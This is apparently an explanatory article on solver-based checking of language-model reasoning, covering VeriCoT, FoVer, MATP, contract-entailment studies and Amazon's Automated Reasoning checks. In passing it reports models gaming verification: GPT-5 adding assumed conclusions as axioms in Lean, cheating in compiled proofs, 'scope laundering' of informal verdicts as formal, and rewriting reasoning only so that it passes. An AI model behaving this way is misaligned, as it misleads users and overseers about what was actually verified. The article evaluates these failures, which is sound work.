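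A fixed list of allowed axioms doesn't work for a logic puzzle, because the premises are themselves axioms and differ from problem to problem. But the Stage 1 file can serve as the list. A program could reject any Stage 2 file that contains an axiom missing from Stage 1, or put the original axioms back before compiling. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which presents a model trained to write Lean proofs, describes a similar check. A program parses the original problem and the returned proof, compares their structures, and discards the proof if the model has altered the problem. The paper reports nine kinds of cheating in code that compiled.

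Such a check would have turned GPT-5's 59 assumed conclusions into failed proofs, which is the right result if the axioms don't support the conclusion. It would not have changed anything for DeepSeek-R1. The check guarantees only that the axioms stay the same, so it would also preserve any premise mistranslated in Stage 1.

### Checking the first translation

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment or a direct reply to it. The closest follow-up is *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026), which cites the experiment as evidence that models add unsupported clauses and miss subtle errors when they check translations. Clark and Katz test each translated sentence without a language model as the judge.

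A hand-built grammar of English derives the possible readings of the sentence. For example, "Every student read a book" has one reading in which the students may have read different books and another in which they all read the same one. A fixed program translates these readings into logic, and the solver Z3 tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If it is, the system accepts the formula. The system rejects the formula only if it has checked every reading and none is equivalent. Otherwise, it gives no verdict.

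Clark and Katz report that when they passed only accepted translations to the solver, every answer the system gave was correct, though it did not answer every problem. The method also helped models repair bad translations. Models fixed 4.8% without feedback, 22.8% with feedback, and 62.6% when they could see the closest valid reading. The test used three existing benchmarks, ProofWriter, RuleTaker and PrOntoQA, but not FOLIO, and at least ProofWriter uses much simpler language than FOLIO.

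A check of this kind covers the stage where DeepSeek-R1 made its errors. The sentence about Tokyo doesn't mention the Olympics, so no reading of it should match a formula about the last Olympic games. The system would have to reject DeepSeek-R1's translation or give no verdict. GPT-5's translation might pass, but the proof would still lack the rule that connects the place to the event. No sentence in the problem states that rule, so the grammar has nothing to analyze, and someone has to decide by other means whether the model may add it.

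## Checking a model's written reasoning when premises are missing

The rule that connects Tokyo to the Olympics is an unstated premise. Ordinary arguments are full of these, and readers supply them without noticing. A program that checks the reasoning a model writes out before its answer can't do the same. It translates each step into logic and tests whether the step follows from the source text and the earlier steps. Few steps follow strictly, so the program must either reject most steps or get the missing premises elsewhere.

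Three systems from 2025 handle missing premises differently. VeriCoT has a language model search for premises that would support each step. FoVer lets the model add common knowledge while it translates the whole argument. MATP tests every step against only the given premises.

### A late fee without a due date

Suppose a model reads a lease and reasons as follows: the landlord may charge a fee if the rent is late, the tenant paid the June rent on 6 June, so a fee is due. With "paid" and "due" standing for days in June, the translation might be

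paid > due → Fee

paid = 6

A solver cannot derive the fee from this, because the rent might have been due on 10 June. The step needs the premise that the due date was before 6 June. If another clause of the lease sets the due date at 1 June, that clause supports the premise. If not, the model might add the assumption that rent is due on the first of the month, which is common but not universal.

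The translation also turns "may charge a fee" into "a fee is due", which adds the unstated assumption that the landlord charges the fee whenever the lease allows it.

If the model may add any premise, it can make almost any conclusion follow. Let K be everything accepted so far and F the next step. Adding the premise K → F, or "if all of this is true, then so is F", always makes F follow. Checking for contradictions rarely excludes this premise, because K and K → F together are equivalent to K and F, which is contradictory only if K already rules out F. In the lease example, the model could prove that a fee is due by adding "if the tenant pays on 6 June, a fee is due", or prove the opposite by adding "if the tenant pays on 6 June, no fee is due". Adding either premise has the same effect as assuming the conclusion outright, as GPT-5 often did in Lean, but the premise looks more like a real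 rule.

Models can write premises for or against a claim on request. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 wrote premises that connect a stated premise to a claim, and the same method produced premises that contradict the claim or leave it open. *VERUS-LM* (2025) describes a pipeline that prompts a model to include implicit and common-sense knowledge, then uses a solver to check for contradictions. That check would accept either version of the lease premise.

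### VeriCoT: searching for support

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a benefit for children who are under 21 and live with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. The model's reasoning has four steps, and VeriCoT finds support for each.

| Step | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | the question |
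| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | common sense: a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies | the document's rule for children under 21 |
| Charlie qualifies | the earlier steps |

VeriCoT processes each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into solver code, using the existing vocabulary where possible. If the vocabulary is too small, the model extends it and tries again, up to three times.
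2. The solver Z3 tests whether the statements accepted so far contradict the step.
3. If they don't, Z3 tests whether they imply it. If they do, the step passes.
4. Otherwise, the language model proposes premises from the source or from common sense and translates them. VeriCoT discards any that contradict the accepted statements, and Z3 tests whether the rest are enough to prove the step.
5. A language-model judge can then review the premises. It decides whether the source supports the premises attributed to it, and whether the common-sense premises are acceptable in context.

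Two of the three ways a reasoning step can fail VeriCoT's check are by being "untranslatable" or "ungrounded". A step is untranslatable if the model cannot express it in the supported logic. One legal argument failed because it said there "might be jurisdictional implications", which is a possibility rather than a definite claim. A step is ungrounded if VeriCoT finds no adequate premises for it. In a puzzle about animals, a model said that the mouse eats the tiger and that no other animal eats anything. The second claim was neither supported by the text nor needed for the argument.

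The third kind of failure is a contradiction. A model argued that certain channels in cell membranes could deliver large drug molecules. According to the source, the channels admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). VeriCoT supplied the common-sense premise that such drug molecules weigh more than that, and Z3 found the conflict. So a supplied premise can also expose a bad step, although a false premise can make VeriCoT reject a good step.

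Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would also report a contradiction if the model had claimed that Charlie is at most 15. But the common-sense premise only caps his age at 18, so he could be 15. Z3 would find the false claim unproved but possible, and VeriCoT would start looking for premises to support it. Refuting the claim would require a premise that Charlie is older than 15, and nobody has supplied one.

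### How much a pass tells the reader

Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three tests: ProofWriter, the LegalBench tax-law questions (SARA), and BioASQ, which has biomedical questions and research abstracts as sources. They also ran a version that supplies no premises. The last column below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Dataset | Passed, no premises supplied | Passed, VeriCoT | Right answers among passes | Right answers among failures |
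| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter | 3.3% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| LegalBench (SARA) | 0.6% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| BioASQ | 2.9% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

Almost no reasoning passes the check unless premises are supplied, even on ProofWriter, whose puzzles state every fact and rule. When premises are supplied, passing is a strong sign that the answer is right on ProofWriter but a weak sign elsewhere. On BioASQ, answers that passed were right only about 4 percentage points more often than answers that failed. About 86 answers passed, so the difference could be due to chance.

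The answer was wrong in about 6% of accepted results on ProofWriter, 13% on SARA and 16% on BioASQ. The share with a flaw anywhere in the reasoning could be higher, since a right answer can rest on a false premise.

When the model's reasoning failed the check, the researchers gave the model the error report and had it revise. The pass rate rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 25.2% on SARA and 33.4% on BioASQ. Overall accuracy changed by less than 2 points on each test, so the model mostly rewrote its reasoning into a form that passes. Among the answers whose reasoning passed, the share that were right fell slightly on ProofWriter and SARA and rose slightly on BioASQ. Including the judge's opinions in the report made little difference.

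### FoVer: a place for common knowledge

*FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) has a model translate a whole argument at once into a Python program that calls Z3. The program has separate parts for the claims in the text, definitions, and common knowledge. The model may add to the common-knowledge part any unstated assumption it considers necessary for the conclusion.

FoVer stops with an error if the claims contradict each other or if the common knowledge contradicts the text, and it drops definitions that cause a conflict. It also stops if the conclusion itself appears among the definitions or the common knowledge, which the code labels "cheating". This never happened in the experiments. But this check detects only the conclusion itself, so "if the tenant pays on 6 June, a fee is due" would pass.

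Pei and colleagues compared FoVer with and without common knowledge on ProofWriter, FOLIO and REVEAL. REVEAL contains reasoning that language models wrote for questions from four collections, along with human labels of whether that reasoning is logically correct. The experiment used two of the collections, StrategyQA and MuSiQue. The figures count programs that fail to run as wrong.

| Dataset | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o, with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with |
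| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter | 95.5% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 91.0% |
| FOLIO | 70.4% | 70.9% | 71.9% | 75.9% |
| REVEAL, StrategyQA | 50.8% | 59.2% | 53.3% | 68.3% |
| REVEAL, MuSiQue | 70.0% | 74.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% |

Adding common knowledge lowered accuracy on ProofWriter because it often conflicts with the puzzles' rules, which makes FoVer stop with an error. It helped most on StrategyQA, where the reasoning leaves the most unstated. Even there, GPT-4o (79.2%) and Claude (75.8%) did better when they judged the reasoning without a solver, largely because many of the solver programs failed to run.

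The gain on FOLIO is odd, since its problems should state every premise needed to solve them. Pei and colleagues traced it to gaps in the benchmark. In one problem, the people who wrote the reference formalization had themselves added a premise missing from the English text, that Lily is a customer.

These results measure agreement with the benchmarks' labels, not whether the added premises are true. Much of the gain on REVEAL probably arose because the human annotators filled in similar gaps.

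### MATP: testing against the given premises only

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 10,830 pieces of reasoning by having ten models answer the same 1,083 problems. They told the models not to rely on outside knowledge. Their system, MATP, uses GPT-4o to translate the premises, reasoning steps and conclusion together into formal logic. The theorem prover Vampire then labels each step True if the given premises prove it, False if they refute it, and Unknown otherwise.

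MATP next tests whether the True steps alone are enough to prove or refute the conclusion. This exposes reasoning whose steps are all correct but don't lead to the answer. GPT-3.5, for example, was supposed to decide whether Fiona is not big and instead proved that Anne is big.

In another case, a small DeepSeek model asserted that "Sally is a gorpus" (a made-up category in the puzzle) and based its argument on this. The statement was not among the premises, so MATP labeled the step Unknown. A system that adds missing premises would need a language model to reject this one, because it does not contradict any of the given premises.

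Zheng and colleagues hand-labeled the steps in 600 pieces of reasoning and compared MATP with two models prompted to judge the steps directly. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

| Dataset | MATP could not evaluate | MATP's score | GPT-4o's score | DeepSeek-R1's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PrOntoQA-OOD | 1.0% | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| ProofWriter | 1.2% | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
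| FOLIO | 31.9% | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

MATP did much better than the prompted models, but it failed to evaluate nearly a third of the reasoning on FOLIO, which has the most natural language of the three datasets. It also used the known correct answers to filter its translations. If Vampire's result for the conclusion disagrees with the correct answer, MATP discards the translation and tries again, up to a limit of three attempts. In real use, a person with a new question has no answer key, so more bad translations would get through.

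On FOLIO, a step can be Unknown because the model made something up, because the step relies on background knowledge, or because the translation is wrong. One problem mentions a "naughty pet dog named Leo", and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that a pet dog is a type of pet. This is true by definition, but GPT-4o translated it as "all dogs are pets", which the premises don't support. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge the need for background knowledge, such as that "low" means "not high", and suggest that a future version should let the model add such facts itself.

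### Contracts and strict logic

Lawyers routinely fill in unstated premises, so contracts are a good test of how much a strict checker rejects. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) started from ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs passages from real non-disclosure agreements with statements about them and labels each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts. The researchers relabeled part of the dataset by strict logic, under which a statement is neutral if it needs any assumption missing from the passage.

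The relabeling moved 71 examples from entailment to neutral, 18 from contradiction to neutral, and 18 from neutral to one of the other labels. The paper gives the number of relabeled examples as 400 in its text and 500 in its table, so between 18% and 22% of them changed from entailment or contradiction to neutral. In one of these, the agreement allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement to be labeled is that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

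Strictness can also go too far. One passage covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The statement that confidential information may include spoken information is labeled neutral because the passage doesn't establish that speech is a way of disclosing information, though few lawyers would doubt that it is. The annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, and most of their disagreements were between entailment and neutral.

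Wang and colleagues tested five models in three modes:

- Direct: the model reads the English text and gives a verdict.
- Formulas: the model translates the text into logic and gives a verdict as if it had run the solver.
- Solver: Z3 computes the verdict from the model's translation.

| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, formulas | Accuracy, solver | Neutral mistaken for entailment, direct | Neutral mistaken for entailment, solver |
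| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 20.3% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 12.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 17.4% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 25.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 30.4% | 11.3% |

The last two columns are shares of all examples. Models that read the English text often accepted statements that the passage did not fully support. Z3 made this mistake less often with every model, but it more often labeled an entailed statement neutral, usually because the formulas lacked a needed assumption.

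In the second mode, the model often gave a definite verdict where Z3, given the same formulas, returned neutral. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", because an informal judgment appears to come from formal reasoning. Its rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid programs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

The paper describes a trade-off in which models gain accuracy through assumptions that the contract doesn't support. The results only partly fit this. The second mode was more accurate than direct reading for three of the five models and more accurate than the solver for all five, but the labels are strict, so an unsupported assumption should usually make an answer wrong. Part of the solver's low accuracy comes from programs that never ran (23.6% of DeepSeek's and 15.6% of Qwen's). Another likely reason is that a model can still give the right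 verdict when its formulas are faulty, whereas Z3 uses only the formulas. Whether the model made unsupported assumptions or gave the right verdict despite faulty formulas, a reader who trusts the verdict because of the formulas is misled.

Z3's verdicts in this experiment weren't purely strict either, because the prompt included an instruction to write legal background assumptions as formulas. For a contract that requires the parties to return materials on request, a model added permissions, obligations and a survival clause that the passage did not contain. Z3 treats all of these as true. Such invented premises may explain why Z3 misclassified some neutral examples as entailment.

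### Who may supply a premise

Strict checking rejects nearly every answer when premises are missing, so a rejection gives the reader almost no information. In VeriCoT's test without supplied premises, at most 3.3% of answers passed. But if a language model supplies the premises, the result again depends on the model's judgment, which the checker was supposed to replace.

The main question is therefore how often supplied premises are wrong, and there is little evidence on it. The most direct figures come from VeriCoT's judge, which is itself a language model.

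| Dataset | Source premises the judge did not accept | Common-sense premises the judge did not accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter | 3.6% | 9.5% |
| LegalBench (SARA) | 6.5% | 16.1% |
| BioASQ | 12.7% | 7.0% |

The judge also considered about a fifth of the common-sense premises unnecessary. If 16.1% of common-sense premises are wrong and the errors are independent, an argument that uses two of them has about a 30% chance of containing at least one wrong premise. The true rates could be higher or lower, because the judge may accept false premises that sound plausible and reject good ones. Having people rate a random sample would give a better estimate.

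The risk also depends on the kind of premise. A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. This is true of everyone, so a person could approve the premise once and a system could reuse it. The due date in a lease applies to only one contract. Common sense can suggest a likely date, but confirming it requires the lease or someone who knows its terms.

For such cases, Wang and colleagues propose that a solver find the smallest set of assumptions that would change a neutral verdict, and that a lawyer decide whether to accept them. In the lease example, the lawyer might answer two short questions about whether the rent was due before 6 June and whether the landlord always charges the fee. They have not tested this proposal. The solver would also need a list of candidate assumptions to choose from. Without one, the single assumption "if the tenant pays on 6 June, a fee is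 due" would always be a small enough set. A model that writes the list would still influence which questions the lawyer sees, but it would no longer answer them.

*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) presents a training method that rewards models for asking for missing information instead of inventing it. The researchers deleted conditions from math problems, and a simulated user always supplied the right condition when the model asked. The paper notes that real users may refuse, be unsure or give only part of the answer. For instance, a tenant may not remember the due date.

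If nobody can supply the premise, the checker can still report a conditional result, such as "a fee is due if the rent was due before 6 June and the landlord charges whenever the lease allows it." VeriCoT already lists the premises that such a report needs. A user who sees only the word "verified" cannot tell that the result depends on those premises.

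## Amazon's service that turns company policies into rules

VeriCoT looks for missing premises each time a model gives an answer. A company that runs a chatbot can establish most of these premises in advance, because the chatbot's answers on a topic such as refunds or parental leave all depend on the same written policy. Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that uses this idea. Language models translate the policy into logical rules once, people at the company can review and correct the rules, and the service then tests every answer against them.

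The service became generally available in August 2025 as part of Bedrock, the platform on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers language models. It only reports a result, and the customer's own software determines whether to show the answer, revise it or pass the question to a person. The most detailed account is *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues. Nearly all of them work at AWS, so the figures below come mostly from Amazon's tests of its own product.

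### From a document to rules

The rules are written in a simple logic that has no "all" or "some". Each rule describes a single case, such as one customer or one visit, using true-or-false facts, numbers and choices from fixed lists. In this form, the club bylaw "only members may vote" would be

mayVote → isMember

The service produces such rules in three steps:

1. It splits the document into passages.
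2. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that logic can express, and writes variables and rules for them. If a rule has a syntax error, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. The service combines the results. It groups variables whose descriptions have similar meanings and replaces each group with one variable.

The last step can leave rules disconnected. If one passage produces the variable tenureMonths and another produces monthsOfService, the solver treats them as two unrelated numbers unless the service merges them.

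Every variable also has an English description, which later guides the translation of answers. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. For example, the description of tenureMonths should include an instruction to convert years to months, or "2 years" may not be translated as 24.

Every later check relies on the rules and descriptions being correct, but reviewing them can be a lot of work. In one of An and colleagues' experiments, a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

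### Comparing three translations

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions. For example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" has the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion that entry is allowed.

An SMT solver then compares the translations. Each pair of a premise P and a conclusion C gets a confidence score:

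confidence = (translations that imply "if P, then C" without ruling out P) / (all translations)

The solver compares meanings, so two translations can agree even if they order or phrase their formulas differently. The condition about ruling out P is needed because a translation that makes P impossible would imply "if P, then C" for any C.

One translation can support another without the reverse being true. Suppose two of three models translate an answer as "a senior may not enter in the low season" and the third as "a senior may not enter". The broader claim implies the narrower one but not vice versa, so the narrower claim scores 3/3 and the broader one 1/3.

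By default, a pair needs a score of 3/3. The service then tests the pair against the rules and reports the first result in this table whose condition is met.

| Result | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Too complex | The text or its translation is too long |
| Translation ambiguous | The confidence score is below the threshold |
| No translations | The policy's variables cannot express the text |
| Impossible | The rules contradict the premise |
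| Invalid | The rules and the premise rule out the conclusion |
| Valid | The rules and the premise imply the conclusion |
| Satisfiable | The rules and the premise allow the conclusion but do not imply it |

The order of the tests matters when a premise contradicts the rules. A contradiction implies the opposite of any conclusion, so without the earlier test for "Impossible", the service would label every such answer "Invalid", even a correct one. If an answer contains several claims, the service reports the worst result among them, and it ranks an ambiguous translation as the worst result.

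### Can a senior visit the park for $35.40?

An and colleagues illustrate the service with a park's admission policy:

- Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that.
- Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of their admission with credits worth $1 each, which they buy in sets of five for $3. Using credits caps the discount at 25%.
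- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it isn't.

| | No credits | 15 credits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash, after using credits | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9.00 |
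| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Expense with tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits, but with 15 credits the visit costs 6 cents less than the budget, even though the discount is smaller. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer valid. Each calculated the $35.75 correctly but dismissed credits because they reduce the discount, without working out what a visit with credits would cost.

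The service did not approve the original answer. It reported "Satisfiable", because the rules don't specify the number of credits and the answer could therefore be true or false. It also gave two scenarios, one in which the senior has credits and gets in, and one in which the senior has none and doesn't. A chatbot can use these to write a better answer. Strictly, the original answer is wrong, because the senior asked whether a visit is possible, and it is.

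The result also depends on which amount the rules tax. An and colleagues apply the tax to the $32.125 the visitor spends. If it applied to the $38.125 admission fee instead, the same purchase would cost about $35.94 and exceed the budget. "Final expense" could mean either amount, and the solver uses whichever one the rules specify.

### Ten wrong approvals

For the main test, An and colleagues started from ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents whose answers hold only under certain conditions. They kept correct answers and made incorrect ones by removing a necessary condition, reversing the answer or combining contradictory conditions. This produced 563 items, 377 valid and 186 invalid. The service extracted the rules from the documents without human review. The researchers ran every item three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

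The service approved 179 answers, meaning that it reported them as "Valid". Of these, 169 were right and 10 were wrong. An and colleagues describe this as a "soundness" of 99.4%, which they define as

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals) / (all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689

This differs from soundness in the logical sense and from precision, which is the share of approvals that are right. Precision was 94.4% (169/179), so about 1 approval in 18 was wrong. Recall, the share of valid answers that the service approved, was 14.9%.

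The table compares the service with some of the alternatives tested. The language-model judges read the policy document and decided directly whether the answer was valid. LINC takes a vote among several translations.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Amazon's "soundness" | Recall | Share of approvals that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's service, three of three agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
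| Amazon's service, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three judgments by language models, all agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |

Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 of the 317 right ones. LINC had the fewest wrong approvals, but it could not formalize 696 of the 1,689 items.

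The service clearly beats the judges on "soundness", Amazon's measure, but much of the difference arises because the service approves fewer answers. Claude with extended thinking approved 671, nearly four times as many as the service did. The service's lead in precision is small enough to be due to chance, especially since the 1,689 decisions come from only 563 different items.

### Why Amazon counts all decisions

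An and colleagues say they chose the measure based on customer feedback. Their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day, and they want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. A rejected answer can be revised or sent to an employee, but a wrongly approved answer might promise someone a loan on terms the company doesn't offer.

The measure answers that question, but as An and colleagues acknowledge, a service can score well by approving very little. One that approved nothing would score 100%. In this test, a program that approved a random 3% of the items would score about 99%, because a third of the items were not valid. Amazon's service approved 10.6% of the items, and 10 of those approvals were wrong. Random approvals at the same rate would have included about 59 wrong ones.

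For a customer who has just received an approved answer, precision is the more useful figure, but it depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. In the test, the service approved 14.9% of valid answers and 1.8% of the others. At those rates, about 1 approval in 160 will be wrong if 5% of the chatbot's answers are wrong, and about 1 in 9 if half are. These estimates assume that real mistakes are as easy to catch as the test's artificial ones, and An and colleagues caution that they may not be.

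AWS's advertising is less precise than the paper. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". In the main test, the service detected 14.9% of the correct responses, and its accuracy in the usual sense (the share of all decisions that were right) was 42.4%. AWS may have based the claim on other tests, but the service's only score near 99% in the main test was for "soundness". A later AWS post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, limits the claim to text that translates unambiguously.

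### Revising answers until they pass

Low recall matters less if the chatbot can revise its answers. An and colleagues tried this with policies from six businesses, using rules that people had reviewed. After three rounds of revision based on the service's feedback, the service approved 46% of answers, up from 9%. Most of the gain came from "Satisfiable" answers, where the two scenarios show which condition is missing. Ambiguous translations improved less, because they often come from a missing or overlapping variable in the policy, which rewording the answer doesn't fix.

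The service judged these revised answers itself, so the increase doesn't show that they were correct. In a similar experiment on the ConditionalQA items, the approved share rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after up to ten rounds. A panel of language-model judges then assessed the final answers, and the reported figures imply that it rejected about four in ten of those the service had approved. Many of those rejections may be mistaken, since the same kind of panel approved only about a third of the valid answers in the main test.

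Firmer evidence comes from 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the documents. After revision, Amazon's service approved an answer to 1 of them, while the panel approved 9 when it supplied the feedback. Three other methods approved all 14.

### Why three translators can agree on a wrong answer

Suppose the service extracts the reversed rule from the club's bylaws:

isMember → mayVote

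Ann writes, "I'm a member. May I vote?", and the chatbot answers yes. All three models faithfully translate the conversation into the premise isMember and the conclusion mayVote, so the confidence score is 3/3. The solver applies the reversed rule and returns "Valid". With the correct rule, it would have returned "Satisfiable".

The translators express only the conversation, not the bylaw, in the policy's variables. The solver then tests all of their translations against the same rules, so adding more translators would not help catch a mistake in those rules. The translators also share the variable descriptions. If the description of tenureMonths wrongly includes unpaid internships, all three will probably count them.

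AWS's post on policy refinement gives an example of a wrong approval caused by the rules. A chatbot wrongly tells a part-time employee with eight months of service that they qualify for parental leave. The translation is correct, but the extracted rules grant leave after six months and don't exclude part-time employees, so the service reports "Valid".

### What human review changed

An and colleagues tested the effect of human review on rules extracted from the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. They used 62 test cases to compare the original rules with a version that people had corrected. The cases included statements copied from the policy and questions and answers written by a language model or by three people. The researchers decided the correct results by hand.

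| | Without review | With review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right approvals | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong approvals | 2 | 0 |
| Amazon's "soundness" | 96.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |

Without review, 2 of the 13 approvals (about 15%) were wrong, an error rate that is hard to see from the "soundness" figure of 96.8%. Review took several hours of work and nearly doubled the number of correct approvals.

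The 100% is weak evidence, because only 18 of the test cases were not valid. Even if the service wrongly approved 15% of such cases, it would have about a 5% chance of approving none of the 18. The reviewers had also used some of the tests while correcting the rules, and only about a third of the tests were new.

One error came to light through a contradiction. The policy begins by stating that passengers get no refund if their flight operated and they didn't travel. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let on board. The service had extracted these as two separate rules:

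- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
- If the passenger was denied boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund.

In one test, a passenger was denied boarding on a flight that operated, and the chatbot correctly answered that a refund was due. The first rule makes this passenger ineligible and the second makes them eligible, so the service reported "Impossible" and listed both rules. From this, the reviewers could see that the first rule lacked an exception. They could correct it by adding "and the passenger was not denied boarding" to its condition.

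Both rules can be true when the flight was canceled. They conflict only in cases like this one, so the error might have gone unnoticed without a test about denied boarding. If the service had missed the second rule, there would have been no contradiction, and the service would have reported the correct answer as "Invalid" and approved the answer that no refund was due.

Other problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund if a flight is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this covers passengers who waited and then traveled. It is also unclear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. Someone at the airline has to settle these questions, because no translation method can.

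### Checks on the rules

The service includes several tools for finding bad rules. The simplest is a linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns such as unused variables, contradictory rules, and groups of rules that share no variables with the rest. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* also advises users to look for rules without a condition. For example, a rule that consists only of "eligibleForParentalLeave" makes everyone eligible, so the service would approve any answer that grants someone leave. Such a rule has the same effect as the axioms GPT-5 added to its Lean files. The reversed bylaw would pass all these checks, because it has a condition and contradicts nothing.

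The service can also generate scenarios, which are combinations of values that the rules allow. A person then decides whether each could really happen. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* gives an example in which a full-time employee is eligible for parental leave after three months, although the policy requires twelve. The scenario is possible because the extracted rule makes employees eligible if they have worked for twelve months, but doesn't make those who have worked less ineligible. The reviewer can reject the scenario and explain why, and the service then proposes a correction.

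For the reversed bylaw, one possible scenario is a non-member who may vote. A reviewer would reject this, and the service might add the correct rule. But the reversed rule could stay in place, because it excludes any member who may not vote, and scenarios include only what the rules allow. To find the error, someone would have to write a test question about a member and expect the result "Satisfiable".

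Reviewers who can't read logic can use the fidelity report, which links each rule to the sentences it came from. For example, "only members may vote" would appear next to the rule extracted from it. The report also scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it. These scores are estimates rather than proofs because they compare rules with English text.

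### Repairs that a person must approve

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced two features that propose repairs. One rewrites variable descriptions that cause ambiguous translations and merges variables that overlap. When a test fails, the other proposes a rule change, simulates its effect on the customer's saved tests, and adjusts it until the tests pass. The customer then sees the changed rules and test results side by side, and no change takes effect until they accept it.

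The parental leave example shows why the repair may take more than one attempt. AWS suggests asking for a rule that makes part-time employees ineligible. If the service only added that rule, an employee who had worked part-time for eight months would be eligible under the old rule and ineligible under the new one. The result would be "Impossible" instead of the expected "Invalid", as in the airline example. To avoid this, the service must also restrict the old rule to full-time employees.

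But a repair can pass the tests and still be wrong. In this example, a rule that excluded only part-time employees with exactly eight months of service could pass all four saved tests. AWS's post is too optimistic for so few tests when it states that customers can "accept with confidence" if the failing tests now pass and the others still do. More usefully, it also advises customers to compare the fidelity reports from before and after the change and to reconsider the repair if the accuracy score has dropped.

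### What "Valid" leaves out

Even with perfect rules, a result of "Valid" covers only the parts of an answer that the policy's variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may report the statement as "Valid".

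The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it could not translate, and AWS advises customers to treat such parts as a warning. But the company's software has to look for them, because a program that checks only for "Valid" will still show the answer.

The service also takes the premises from the conversation as given. If an employee claims to have worked full-time for 18 months, "Valid" means that the answer is right for someone with that record. The company would have to check its own records to verify the claim.

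### An outside trial

No one outside Amazon appears to have published error rates for the service. Amazon's version of the ConditionalQA data isn't public, so others can't repeat the main test exactly, but any customer could run a similar one.

*The cure?* (2025), a small informal trial by the German consultancy tecRacer, used an invented company that insures people against mythical creatures. The company's policy covers at most 50 zombies per incident, and the chatbot correctly answered that basic insurance did not cover a client with 51. The service reported "Valid" in one run and "Translation ambiguous" in another, where the question had "plans to held" instead of "plans to hold". The difference could come from the typo or from random variation in the models' translations.

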